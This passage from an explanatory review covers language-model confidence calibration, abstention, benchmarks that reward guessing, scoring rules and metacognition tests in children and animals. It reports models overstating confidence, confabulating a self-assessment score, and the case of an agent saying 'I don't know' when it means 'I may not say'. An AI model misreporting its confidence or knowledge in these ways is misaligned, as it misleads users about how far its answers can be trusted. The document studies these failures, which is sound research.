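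On 5,000 trivia questions, four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters scored between 0.15 and 0.30 on this measure. The most accurate model, Gemma-2 (63% right), had the least informative confidence, while the least accurate, the base version of Llama 3 (48% right), had the most informative. This pattern did not recur on a second set of questions, and four models are too few to establish a general relation between accuracy and how informative a model's confidence is.

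Cacioli also had to correct the automatic scoring, which had missed 53% of one model's right answers and 26% of another's, mainly because it failed to detect right answers inside longer sentences. Such errors make a model that answers at length look overconfident. After the correction, the model that had ranked first for how informative its confidence was fell to third.

### Stated confidence and token probabilities

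*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that token probabilities and stated confidence are not interchangeable, since either can be well calibrated when the other is not. Users mostly rely on stated confidence.

Models often state about the same confidence for every answer. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* tested several models on 2,487 questions in the style of US medical exams. Their typical stated confidence ranged from 90 to 100 out of 100, and it stayed above 80 whether the answers were right or wrong. Token probabilities were also high, but they exceeded 80% significantly more often for right answers than for wrong ones. When a model was wrong, it had often spread its probability over several options.

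A nursing exam gave similar results. In *Performance of the Large Language Models on the Chinese National Nurse Licensure*, four AI systems answered 237 questions and rated their confidence. Each gave a rating of 8 or more to between 88% and 94% of its wrong answers, but the percentages for the two most accurate systems are based on only 32 and 35 wrong answers.

Part of the problem is the scale on which agents state their confidence. In *Rescaling confidence*, Liu and colleagues tested different scales and report that on the usual scale of 0 to 100, more than 75% of responses fell on three values. This clustering makes it hard to choose a confidence threshold below which an agent should ask for help, because moving the threshold slightly either changes nothing or affects a large block of answers at once. A scale of 0 to 20 consistently improved metacognitive efficiency.

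*Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) offers another solution. When a model writes "95", it also gives some probability to other digits in each position, and a weighted average over these digits yields a finer figure. With the model Qwen3-32B on four sets of classification questions, this average had an AUROC (on a scale of 0 to 100) 0.9 points higher than the plain stated figure and 4.7 points higher than the answer's token probability, so even the stated figure beat the token probability by almost 4 points. With the finer figure, reaching 98% accuracy required rejecting 28.1% of the answers, compared with 39.7% with coarser thresholds.

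Token probabilities can be badly calibrated too. *Instinct vs. Reflection* (2026) tested models on questions with images. The calibration error of their token probabilities was usually below 5 points on a set of science questions, but GPT-4o's error reached almost 55 points on AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams.

Comparisons between stated and token-based confidence are not always fair. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports calibration errors of 0.16 to 0.27 for stated confidence in four models, and 0.03 to 0.11 for token-based confidence. But the researchers had already adjusted the token-based confidence to match accuracy. When they adjusted the stated confidence in a similar way, its errors fell to between 0.005 and 0.032. The gap in AUROC remained, because adjusting confidence values without changing their order cannot affect AUROC.

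*Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) audits studies that compare the two signals and finds that their procedures differ, including how they elicit and calculate each signal. The Qwen3 result is also an exception to the advantage that Steyvers and Peters report for token probabilities.

Confidence can also be compared with a model's internal uncertainty rather than with its accuracy. Liu and colleagues call the match between expressed and internal uncertainty faithful calibration. If the pit-stop agent would choose 25 seconds in 95 of 100 repeated runs and tells the user it is 95% sure, its words are faithful to its internal uncertainty. But if it is right on only half of the requests where it is this consistent, its confidence is far too high. Training it to say "50%" in such cases would make its reports well calibrated, but they would no longer match its internal uncertainty.

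A user deciding whether to rely on an answer mainly needs confidence that matches accuracy. Faithfulness matters more to a developer who wants to know whether a model expresses its internal uncertainty. In the studies that Liu and colleagues review, leading models largely fail to do so. Telling a model in the prompt that it has good metacognition improved faithfulness considerably, as did adding a training signal based on metacognitive accuracy.

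### Post-training and long reasoning

After a language model has learned to continue text, developers usually train it further to follow instructions and hold conversations, which is called post-training. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared six models before and after this step. Accuracy rose by 3.7 points on average, but calibration error rose by 13.1 points. Formatting the question as a chat added another 2.7 points of error. Most people use post-trained models through chat, so a model's calibration before post-training is a poor guide to the calibration of the product they use.

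The damage to sensitivity may be much smaller. In Cacioli's trivia test, the base version of Llama 3 had an AUROC of 0.85 and the post-trained version 0.83. On the second set of questions, the post-trained version's confidence was slightly more informative. These results come from only one pair of models, but if the pattern holds for other models, relabelling could repair much of the harm from post-training, as with agent B.

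Many recent models also write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and several studies find that this makes them more confident without making them more accurate. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) looked at questions that models got wrong at every level of reasoning effort. Calibration error rose by 7 points for o3-mini and by 2 points for Claude between low and high effort. Because all the answers in this set were wrong, any rise in confidence counted as a rise in error. The result shows that longer reasoning can make models more confident in wrong answers, but the set excludes questions that longer reasoning helped them get right.

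*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) reports larger effects. Gemini 2.5 Flash predicted how confident expert panels were in scientific claims. On claims about climate change, its average prediction was 6 points too high without reasoning and 21.3 points too high with a budget of 384 tokens. On claims from the International Agency for Research on Cancer, the excess grew from 15.6 to 35.6 points. However, this task measures confidence in other people's claims, and a model might judge its own answers differently.

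One explanation is that a model settles on a guess early and then produces reasoning that supports it. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025), gpt-oss-20b first wrote that an event happened "maybe in 2005" and later that it was "fairly sure", but the date was wrong. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) expresses this idea mathematically. If the first guess fixes the answer, and confidence depends on how much of the reasoning agrees with that guess, then more reasoning raises confidence while accuracy stays the same. The argument does not apply when reasoning leads a model to change its answer.

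This may be why *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) found the opposite on tasks with many valid solutions. Models that reasoned at length became less confident as the tasks got more complex, while those that reasoned briefly stayed highly confident even as they missed more solutions. Having to look for more solutions may keep a model from only justifying its first one.

### Comparisons with people

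People are often overconfident too. *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) compared chatbots with people in five studies. The participants predicted American football games and Oscar winners, identified sketches, and answered two sets of trivia questions. Besides rating their confidence in each answer, they estimated how many they had got right in total. The researchers measured calibration as the difference between this estimate and the actual number.

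Chatbots were better calibrated than people in 13 of 24 comparisons, about equal in 4 and worse in 7. On AUROC they were better in 10 of 28 comparisons, equal in 14 and worse in 4. The results varied widely between tasks and models, and most of the chatbots were overconfident on most tasks. Claude Sonnet was an exception in the first trivia study, where it got 16.2 of 22 questions right on average but estimated 15.1.

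The sketches produced the clearest difference. Before the main round of 20 sketches, people predicted they would identify 13.1 on average. They identified 12.4, and afterwards lowered their estimate to 12.9. ChatGPT did about as well, with 12.5, but its estimate rose from 13.2 beforehand to 16.1 afterwards. Gemini identified fewer than one sketch on average and afterwards estimated that it had identified 14.4. Cash and colleagues suggest that people can use the experience of struggling with a task to judge how well they did, and that chatbots may lack this experience. But Claude Haiku's estimates improved after the task in both trivia studies.

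Some of the samples are small. The football study had about 500 people but only nine or ten weekly runs of each chatbot, and the Oscars study had 15 runs of each. Later studies used up to 100 runs, but repeated runs of one model are not independent the way different people are. The models tested date from 2023 to early 2025, so the figures may not describe current models.

Steyvers and Peters add that the AUROC comparison did not control for accuracy. In the first trivia study, people got 11.5 of 22 two-option questions right, barely better than guessing, and had an AUROC of 0.50. Someone who is guessing has almost no evidence to base confidence on, so this score does not show that people are poor judges of their own knowledge. But accuracy cannot explain the whole result, because Gemini got only 9.8 questions right and still had an AUROC of 0.62.

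People and models also seem to respond differently as questions get harder. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) describes a study by Sun and colleagues in which every model was overconfident by 20 to 60 points. People in that study became less biased when they were uncertain, but the models became more biased because their confidence fell more slowly than their accuracy.

### What readers take from an answer

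A knowledge report helps only if its reader draws the right conclusion. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 301 people. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. Each participant read a model's explanations for 40 answers and estimated the chance that each answer was right. Participants did not see the model's own confidence, which the researchers took from its token probabilities.

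Readers given the models' usual explanations could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. The readers' AUROC was about 0.6, compared with about 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' own confidence. Readers of the multiple-choice explanations also greatly overestimated how often the models were right.

In a second experiment, the researchers had the models write explanations that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", whatever their actual confidence. Readers' estimates followed these phrases. The researchers then kept only the cases in which the phrase happened to match the model's confidence, and readers did much better on these:

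| Model | ECE: model | ECE: readers, usual wording | ECE: readers, matched wording | AUROC: model | AUROC: readers, usual wording | AUROC: readers, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

The gains are probably somewhat overstated. The researchers chose the confidence cutoffs between the three phrases to get the best results on the same data, and no group of readers saw only matched explanations. But the exact cutoffs did not matter much. For GPT-3.5, readers' average AUROC across all the cutoffs tried was 0.649, above the 0.589 for the usual wording.

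Long explanations also made readers more confident than short ones, and short ones made them more confident than a bare statement such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]". The extra text did not help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statement. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that post-training may contribute to this, because people tend to prefer longer and more detailed answers and developers train models on those preferences.

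Better judgements about the model did not lead to better answers. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also chose an answer themselves, and they chose the model's 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. Matched wording did not raise their accuracy, because people who recognised a doubtful answer usually did not know the right one.

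## Saying "I don't know" instead of guessing

An agent that doubts its answer can decline to give it, which researchers call abstention. But a bare refusal can mislead, because an agent may have different reasons for not answering, and each leaves the user with something different to do:

- "I don't know." The answer exists and someone else may have it, as with the cut-off for a quick pit stop. The user can supply it or look elsewhere.
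- "Nobody knows." No one has the answer, for example to how long a stop would have taken if a wheel nut had not jammed. More searching is a waste of time.
- "The question is faulty." It assumes something false, such as a race that never took place. The user has to correct it.
- "I may not say." The agent has the answer, but a rule forbids sharing it, as with a driver's medical records. The user needs permission.

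An agent that says "I don't know" when it means "I may not say" is giving a false knowledge report.

Tests often treat "I don't know" and "this does not exist" as the same reply. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* gave 57 language models 200 invented species names to classify and let them answer "NA" for species they did not know. The models gave a classification in 33.6% of their replies, with rates for individual models ranging from 0.5% to 92%. "NA" was the right reply, but it does not show whether a model noticed that the species was invented or only failed to recognise the name. A model that answered "NA" to every name, real or invented, would also have got these questions right.

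### Errors that follow from training

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain why models so often guess when they could abstain. Their subject is the plausible false statement, or hallucination, and their argument has three premises:

1. Training a model to imitate text leads it to produce some false statements, even if everything in the text is true.
2. Most tests give no credit for abstaining, so guessing raises a model's score.
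3. Developers select and train models for high scores on these tests, so guessing survives later training.

The argument for the first premise compares writing true statements with recognising them. Imagine a pile of statements, half of them true ones from the training text and half random errors. A language model can sort the pile if it accepts every statement to which it gives a probability above a certain threshold. Kalai and colleagues prove that

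error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when sorting − (number of valid statements ÷ number of possible errors) − δ

Here δ is the difference between how often statements above the threshold occur in the model's output and how often they occur in the training text. Training on text pushes δ towards zero, so a model that rates many true statements below the threshold must produce low-rated statements about as often as they occur in the training text, and most low-rated statements are errors.

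Birthdays are a good example because a person's name doesn't reveal the date. Suppose 20% of the birthday statements in the training text concern people whose birthday appears only once. By an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, the share of items that appear once in a sample is roughly the chance that the next item will be new. So about 20% of further statements would concern people whose birthday the model has never read. If the model gives dates for these people as often as the text would, nearly all of those dates will be wrong, since only one date in 365 is right for each person. The model should therefore get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

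The exact theorem subtracts a correction for sample size. When δ is zero, it guarantees an error rate of at least about 18% with 100 million training examples, but only about 8% with one million.

*Innovation* (2026) objects that an earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Vempala, defines a fact as anything the source of the training text could produce. For a model trained on Wikipedia, a true statement missing from Wikipedia would then count as a hallucination. The 2025 version avoids this problem by defining an error as a false statement. But the birthday result still covers only facts that follow no pattern, not facts a model can work out from others, like the cost of the unseen road in the KWIK example.

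Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations are avoidable, although other writers have concluded that they are inevitable. Their example is a program with a calculator and a database of answers, which would never hallucinate if it said "I don't know" to everything else. This is possible because the program abstains far more often than the training text does, which makes its δ large. A good model should therefore be badly calibrated in the sense that δ measures, though its stated confidence can still match its accuracy, which is the usual meaning of calibration.

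The database program avoids wrong answers but can answer only a narrow range of questions. Kalai and colleagues cite proofs that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce some valid ones.

There are also many errors that the theory does not explain. Publications are usually mentioned in many places, so the argument about one-off facts predicts few errors about them, yet models have often made up references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the models represent such facts poorly. They explain letter-counting errors similarly. DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out as it reasons, correctly counted one.

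### Tests that reward guessing

A test that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know" rewards guessing. A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average and abstaining earns none, so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right raises the expected score. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine grade answers only as right or wrong. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but under its instructions "I don't know" may still score lower than an answer with factual errors.

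Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, compare two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined the rest. Ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it made almost four times as many errors. When both were told to guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%.

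The same figures suggest that roughly nine in ten of the answers GPT-5-mini withheld would have been wrong. When it guessed instead of abstaining, it gave about 6 more right answers per 100 questions and 56 more wrong ones.

Kalai and colleagues argue that better search tools alone won't stop models from guessing, because tests that reward guessing still do so when a search fails. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, adds that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no available answer.

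Some tests already measure confidence, but a model can report its confidence accurately and still give false answers instead of saying "I don't know". Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, reports calibration error alongside accuracy. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model would have a calibration error of zero if it answered every question wrongly and stated 0% confidence each time.

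Kalai and colleagues concede that "right", "wrong" and "I don't know" are crude categories that leave out hedged answers and small mistakes, but they argue that three categories are better than two. The omission is more serious for an agent that can ask for help. Their definition of an error depends only on the prompt and the response, so it cannot cover a user who asks about phones but means landlines. The pit-stop request is a similar case, and the best response is to ask a clarifying question.

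The third premise has the least direct support. The two papers show that popular tests reward guessing and that developers publish scores on them, but neither reports an experiment that changes the tests and then measures how newly trained models behave. GPT-5-mini declined to answer 63% of the SimpleQA questions even though most tests discourage this, so a developer can evidently resist the incentive.

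Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) provide closer evidence in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, which studies a training reward that works like these tests. They trained Qwen2.5-7B by reinforcement learning, giving it one point for a right answer and nothing otherwise. On six sets of questions unlike the training task, the model's calibration error rose from 0.40 to 0.46. Its AUROC fell from 0.54 to 0.50, which means its stated confidence no longer helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones. But on the training task, calibration error fell from 0.53 to 0.37 and accuracy rose from 40% to 63%.

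### Stating the cost of a wrong answer

Kalai and colleagues propose that existing tests should penalise wrong answers and state the penalty in the question. The test sets a confidence threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Answering beats abstaining when p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t) > 0. Multiplying by (1 − t) gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t > 0, which simplifies to p > t.

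With t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints 2 by mistake.) An answer that is 80% likely to be right is worth 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average, and one that is 60% likely is worth −0.6. A test can create the same incentive by giving 0.75 points for abstaining and nothing for a wrong answer.

Agents A and B from the previous section both get 70 of 100 requests right, but this scoring separates them at t = 0.75. Agent A always reports 70% confidence, so it abstains every time and scores 0. Agent B answers only the 70 requests on which it reports 90% confidence, gets them all right and scores 70. At t = 0.5, where a wrong answer subtracts 1 point, both agents answer everything and score 40. Agent B loses its advantage because the 60% confidence it reports in its wrong answers is too high.

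Kalai and colleagues tested whether the scoring changes which models look best. They had four leading models answer each SimpleQA question twice, judge whether the two answers agreed, and abstain if they did not. The table gives average scores without and with this check.

| Model | Accuracy, scoring not stated | Penalty of 1, not stated | Penalty of 1, stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
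| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. But with a penalty of 1, the check raised every score, whether or not the question stated the penalty.

Stating the penalty helps in a different way, by letting a model adapt to it. Without the check, all four models scored higher when they knew about the penalty, but they did not adapt enough. At stated penalties of 3 and 9, every model without the check scored below zero, so each would have done better by never answering.

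Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely state a threshold, so a test with a hidden penalty is closer to ordinary use. The right penalty also varies, since a made-up acronym does less harm than a made-up weight limit for a lift.

### Training a model to abstain

The simplest way to teach abstention is to find the questions a model gets wrong and train it to express uncertainty on them. The R-Tuning method does this by sorting the training questions into known and unknown, then adding an expression of uncertainty to the answers for the unknown ones. The model may learn to express uncertainty too often.

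*What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) tries to reduce this risk with knowledge-weighted fine-tuning, which grades how well the model knows each fact:

1. The model answers each training question five times, with different example questions in the prompt each time.
2. A second model marks the answers, and the share of right ones becomes the knowledge score.
3. Training gives more weight to questions with higher scores, from one sixth for a score of 0 up to 1 for a perfect score. This limits how strongly the model learns to state facts it does not have, which earlier work linked to hallucination.
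4. If the score is 0, the training answer ends with an "I don't know" marker.

The trained model gives an answer and then flags it as doubtful, so the user still sees any right answer it flags by mistake. The table compares the two methods on the small model Llama 3.2-3B. The paper reports how many right answers each method flagged, and the share of wrong answers can be calculated from its other figures.

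| Questions | Method | Right answers flagged | Wrong answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval (general) | R-Tuning | 50% | about 90% |
| HaluEval (general) | Knowledge-weighted | 11% | about 56% |
| MedQA (medicine) | R-Tuning | 75% | about 90% |
| MedQA (medicine) | Knowledge-weighted | 22% | about 51% |
| SciQ (science) | R-Tuning | 44% | about 74% |
| SciQ (science) | Knowledge-weighted | 4% | about 22% |

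Knowledge-weighted training produced far fewer needless flags but left many more errors unflagged. On the science questions, almost four in five wrong answers carried no flag. Part of the improvement comes from flagging less often, which is better only if a needless flag does more harm than an unflagged error. On the medical questions, though, the method separated right from wrong answers better than R-Tuning, which flagged most of both.

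The weighting seems to matter, because needless flags on the medical questions rose from 22% to 42% when the researchers gave every question the same weight. The full method was less accurate than ordinary fine-tuning on the general questions (29.8% versus 31.0%) and the medical ones (18.5% versus 20.4%), and had almost the same accuracy on the science ones.

Five answers are also a small sample. A model that gets a question right 30% of the time will fail all five attempts about one time in six, and training will then treat the fact as unknown.

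### Training honest confidence

A model that learns when to abstain also learns a fixed level of caution, which may not suit every user. The alternative is to train it to report an honest probability and let each user choose a threshold. Damani and colleagues do this by subtracting a Brier penalty, the squared gap between confidence and outcome, from the usual reward:

reward = outcome − (q − outcome)²

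The outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the model's stated confidence. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²] = p² − (q − p)²

The term (q − p)² is zero when the model states its true chance of being right, and overstating or understating that chance lowers the reward. For an answer that is 60% likely to be right, the average reward is 0.36 if the model states 60%, 0.27 if it states 90% and 0.20 if it states 100%. Because p² grows with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

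A scoring rule is called proper if honesty gives the best expected score. Some plausible penalties are not proper. Suppose the penalty were the gap between confidence and outcome, rather than the square of that gap. For an answer with a 60% chance of being correct, the average penalty would be 0.48 for stating 60% and 0.40 for stating 100%, so the model would learn to exaggerate its confidence.

Damani and colleagues show that even a proper scoring rule, the logarithmic score, can reward wrong answers. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, given with 50% confidence, would on average earn 0.5 points for correctness and lose about 0.69 for uncertainty. An answer certain to be wrong, given with 0% confidence, would score higher, at exactly zero. The Brier penalty avoids this problem because it never exceeds 1 point.

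Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two paragraphs. They removed none, one or both paragraphs, so the model sometimes lacked the facts it needed. They also trained a separate classifier to judge answers from the model trained with the ordinary reward.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Other sets: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
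| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| The same, with a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Reward with Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The Brier penalty almost eliminated calibration error on the training task and lowered accuracy by about one point. On unfamiliar questions, the remaining error of 0.21 is still large, so a user who set a threshold of 75% could not rely on that figure. The classifier did nearly as well on the training task but generalised less well, and it requires running a second large model.

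The result for mathematics was similar, with calibration error falling from 0.26 to 0.10. In a variant, the researchers first trained the model on written examples of reasoning about uncertainty. This gave the best calibration, but accuracy on other kinds of questions dropped significantly.

*Know More, Know Clearer* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the model's token probabilities instead of its stated confidence. The method sorts questions into those the model has mastered, those that confuse it and those it lacks the knowledge to answer. It first trains the model on material suited to each group. Reinforcement learning then concentrates the model's probabilities when its reasoning leads to a right answer and spreads them out when it leads to a wrong one.

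### AA-Omniscience

Jackson, Keating and colleagues at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, introduced *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a factual test that penalises wrong answers. The first version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1 point and an abstention scored 0, so answering raised a model's expected score only if the answer was more than 50% likely to be right. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported that at the test's launch in November 2025, all but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones.

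In October 2026 the company released version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. It removed "saturated" questions, which had become so easy that they no longer distinguished between models. This change alone lowers most models' scores, so comparing scores across the two versions doesn't measure progress. In August, the company had also upgraded the models that grade answers for its main index (Artificial Analysis, 2026), and this raised scores slightly.

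The test reports accuracy, a net score (the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones) and a hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

This is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not get right. It is easy to mistake for the share of a model's answers that are wrong, which can be much lower.

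In the current results on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 at its maximum setting has the highest net score, 67, and the highest accuracy, 79%. These figures imply that it gets about 12% of the questions wrong and leaves about 9% unanswered or partly answered. Only about one in eight of its answers is wrong, but its hallucination rate is roughly 12/21, or 57%, which means that when it lacks an answer, it still guesses more often than not.

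Two Gemini 4 models, Carbon at its medium setting and Argon at its high setting, have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4% each. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third lowest, at 8%. A low rate doesn't require much knowledge, since a model that refused every question would have a rate of 0% and a net score of 0.

Needless refusals can even improve the rate. Suppose a model gets 60 questions right, gets 20 wrong and declines 20. Its rate is 20/40, or 50%. If it also declined 20 of the questions it got right, the rate would fall to 20/60, or 33%. Its net score would drop from 40 to 20, so readers need to consider both figures together.

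This affects the company's Intelligence Index, where Artificial Analysis gives accuracy a weight of 10% and one minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. A model with 79 right answers, 12 wrong ones and 9 abstentions would get 7.9 + 5 × (1 − 12/21), or about 10.04 index points. If it answered one of those 9 questions correctly instead of abstaining, it would get 8.0 + 5 × (1 − 12/20), or 10.00. The extra right answer would slightly lower its index, even though its net score would rise from 67 to 68.

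## Testing self-knowledge without relying on what the agent says

A language model can describe its own thinking without having monitored it. Its training text contains many passages in which people explain how sure they are and why, and the model can produce similar sentences when the context calls for them. In Ackerman's *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025), Claude Opus 4.1 had to choose between answering a question and passing it to a teammate. Its prompt listed 50 earlier questions with its own answers, but did not show which were right. The model still cited a score to justify its choices, giving 11 out of 50 when it passed a question on and 32 out of 50 when it decided to answer one.

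Verbal reports can also miss an ability that a speaker has. Kim, Paulus and colleagues (2016), in *Young Children's Sensitivity to Their Own Ignorance in Informing Others*, tested 36 children aged three and four. An adult wanted to know which toy was in a box, and each child could tell him or leave that to the experimenter. The children agreed to tell him in 63% of trials when they knew which toy it was, 47% when they had seen two toys that might be in the box, and 33% when they had seen none. But when the experimenter asked them directly whether they knew, children who had seen two toys often said they did.

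Answers also depend on who asks. In Meyer, Proft and colleagues' (2026) *Three‐year‐old Children Make Explicit Metacognitive Judgments*, a partner who needed the child's advice asked about an animal behind a blurry window. Three-year-olds admitted in 81% of trials that they did not know which animal it was. In another group, the experimenter who had hidden the animal asked the question, and children admitted not knowing in only 45% of trials.

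### Declining, searching and asking

Psychologists who study animals cannot ask their subjects how confident they are, so they infer confidence from choices. In an opt-out test, the subject may decline a trial, usually for a small but certain reward or to avoid a penalty. Suppose a monkey gets 70% of trials right when it has to answer all of them. Its accuracy on the trials it accepts will stay at about 70% if it declines at random, but will rise if it mostly declines trials it would get wrong. In an information-seeking test, the subject can look for missing information before it chooses.

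Proust (2019), in *From Comparative Studies to Interdisciplinary Research on Metacognition*, sets out criteria by the psychologist Robert Hampton for when such behaviour counts as metacognition. The subject must perform a main behaviour that researchers can score, such as picking the right picture, and must sometimes fail at it. A second behaviour, such as declining, must regulate the main one and improve performance. Three further criteria rule out simpler explanations, such as the subject reacting to something visible in the situation or to its own hesitation.

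Goupil, Romand-Monnier and Kouider (2016), in *Infants ask for help when they know they don’t know*, adapted a memory test for rhesus monkeys to 80 infants aged 20 months:

1. An experimenter hid a toy under one of two boxes. In "possible" trials the infant watched, and in "impossible" trials a curtain blocked the view.
2. In possible trials, the curtain then hid both boxes for 3, 6, 9 or 12 seconds.
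3. The infant pointed to a box, and the experimenter pushed it forward. If the infant had chosen wrongly, it was empty.
4. Half of the infants had another option. In two impossible practice trials, they had learned that if they looked at their parent, the parent would push the right box forward. The other half had no such lesson, and their parents did not respond.

Infants who could ask for help pointed to the right box 66% of the time, compared with 56% for those who could not. They made fewer wrong choices but about as many right ones. Extra motivation is therefore an unlikely explanation, because it should have produced more right choices. They also asked more often in impossible trials and after longer delays. Of the 40 infants who could ask, 14 never did, and their accuracy was 56%, the same as that of the group that could not ask.

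The size of the gain is harder to explain. An infant who has forgotten where the toy is will still point to the right box half the time, so asking in such trials removes as many right choices as wrong ones. The infants made about 1.4 requests each in roughly eight trials. If they asked only when they had forgotten, this should raise accuracy by one or two percentage points. Either they also asked when they were leaning towards the wrong box, or part of the ten-point gap is due to chance. Goupil and colleagues also excluded 51 other infants, 21 of them because they did not point to a box in the practice trials.

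### The associative objection

Some psychologists argue that an animal can pass an opt-out test by learning from reward alone. Suppose a monkey has to judge whether a pattern of dots is sparse or dense. A right answer earns one treat, a wrong answer brings a time-out as bad as losing a treat, and declining earns 0.2 treats. With a clear pattern, the monkey is right 95% of the time and gains 0.9 treats on average. With a borderline pattern, it is right half the time and gains nothing on average. If it remembers only the average reward for answering each pattern, it will learn to answer the clear ones and decline the borderline ones without monitoring its own uncertainty.

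Researchers can test this objection by switching to new stimuli, for which the animal has no reward history. If it declines the hard ones from the start, remembered rewards for particular stimuli cannot be the reason. But new stimuli may look hard in the same way as old ones, so the animal could have learned to avoid a general feature such as blur. Researchers can also make the animal choose before it sees the test. In a memory task, it can study a picture, wait, and then accept or decline the test before the answer options appear. The animal then has no difficult display to avoid, although it might still have learned to decline after long waits.

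The infant study included some of these safeguards. Each infant had at most two trials at each level of difficulty, and requests for help did not increase over the session, as they would if the infants were gradually learning from reward. The infants had learned how to ask during impossible trials only, but those who could ask also did better on possible trials, scoring 69% against 57% for those who could not. Infants without the option to ask sometimes looked at their parents too, but no more often when the trial was hard, which suggests that the others were not turning to a parent simply because no answer came to mind. These results do not fully rule out the possibility that the infants responded to the length of the wait.

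The same laboratory addressed that possibility in Goupil and Kouider's (2016) *Behavioral and Neural Indices of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Preverbal Infants*. Infants aged 18 months pointed to a box and then searched it for a toy that was out of reach in a hidden pocket. They searched longer when they had chosen the right box, although nothing had yet shown them whether they were right. Longer delays did not clearly shorten the search, as they should have if the delay itself or fading memory had directly determined how long the infants searched. Search times differed between right and wrong choices only after the shortest delay, which was also the only one at which the infants chose better than chance.

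The best control keeps the stimulus the same. In an experiment that Proust describes, rats sniffed a mixture of two odours and indicated which was stronger. The reward came several seconds later, and a rat could stop waiting and start a new trial. Even for the same mixture, the rats' willingness to wait differed between right and wrong choices. The average past reward for a mixture is the same in both cases, so it can't explain the difference.

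Other experiments are less decisive. In one study, monkeys collected tokens for correct classifications and lost them all if they made a mistake. Before classifying a pattern, they could cash in their tokens and take a time-out, and they did so mostly when they were uncertain. They still had to classify the pattern afterwards, so they were not cashing in just to avoid it. But they could see the pattern when they chose, so they might have learned to cash in when a pattern was borderline.

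### Monitoring without a concept of mind

Proust accepts that animals learn from reward in these tests, but argues that they can also learn which signals from their own processing usually precede success. These signals include how quickly an answer comes and how many possibilities a question brings to mind. In her view, they produce feelings of certainty or doubt that guide an animal's choice, even if the animal has no concept of memory or knowledge. She calls this procedural metacognition and distinguishes it from conceptual metacognition, which involves judgements such as "I have forgotten".

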